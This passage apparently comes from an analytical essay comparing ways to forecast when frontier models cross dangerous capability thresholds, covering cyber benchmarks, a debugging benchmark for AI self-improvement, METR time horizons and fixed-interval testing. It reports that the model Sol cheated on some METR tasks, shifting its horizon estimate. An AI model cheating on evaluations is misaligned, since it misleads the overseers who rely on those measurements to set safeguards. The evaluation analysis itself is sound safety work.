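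Scores are also easier to collect than costs because testers don't need to record the spending on every attempt. Their main weakness is that they have little room to rise once models pass nearly every task. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, and OpenAI retired the set before assessing Astra. Cost is most useful as a supplement to scores on tests that models have nearly solved.

Scores would have misled a developer about the Critical level much as costs would have. Irregular described Sol as only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and did not regard it as reaching a new threshold. It noted that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found. Sol's ExploitBench result was more worrying, at 78.5% according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But on newer flaws from June to August, Sol scored 11.5% and Astra 39.0%. Some of Sol's higher score may have come from remembering old flaws,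 although the new ones may also be harder.

OpenAI already uses one benchmark much like a leading indicator. Models try to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. The company expects debugging to be an "early bellwether" of wider research ability because it involves a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. Astra scored 78.05%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. If debugging improves before other research skills, the benchmark will provide a warning without any cost data.

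The most explicit forecast of this kind is based on time horizons. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks at a 50% success rate. It projected that further development was unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months, and argued that even 20 hours would be too short for a model to automate AI research or survive independently of people. Like the cost trigger, this forecast combines a level that matters, a rate of change and a period of notice. About seven months later, METR's usual method gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, which is consistent with the projection. But when METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours. Forecasting time horizons doesn't require guessing an attacker's budget, but scoring rules can affect the forecast as much as they affect cost.

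Testing at fixed intervals requires no forecast and limits how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A developer can add a safety margin for possible improvement between tests. If elicitation cost falls 4-fold every four months, it falls about 2.8-fold in three months, so an alarm for quarterly tests would need a margin at least that large, plus an allowance for the time needed to prepare safeguards.

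Testing at fixed intervals fails when a new model arrives soon after a test. A developer that tested on July 9, 2026 and then every three months would next have tested on October 9, five weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI caught the change because it tested Astra during development. If elicitation cost kept falling at the same rate, it would fall only about 1.4-fold between monthly tests, and testers would need about 64 successes each time to distinguish that change from luck.
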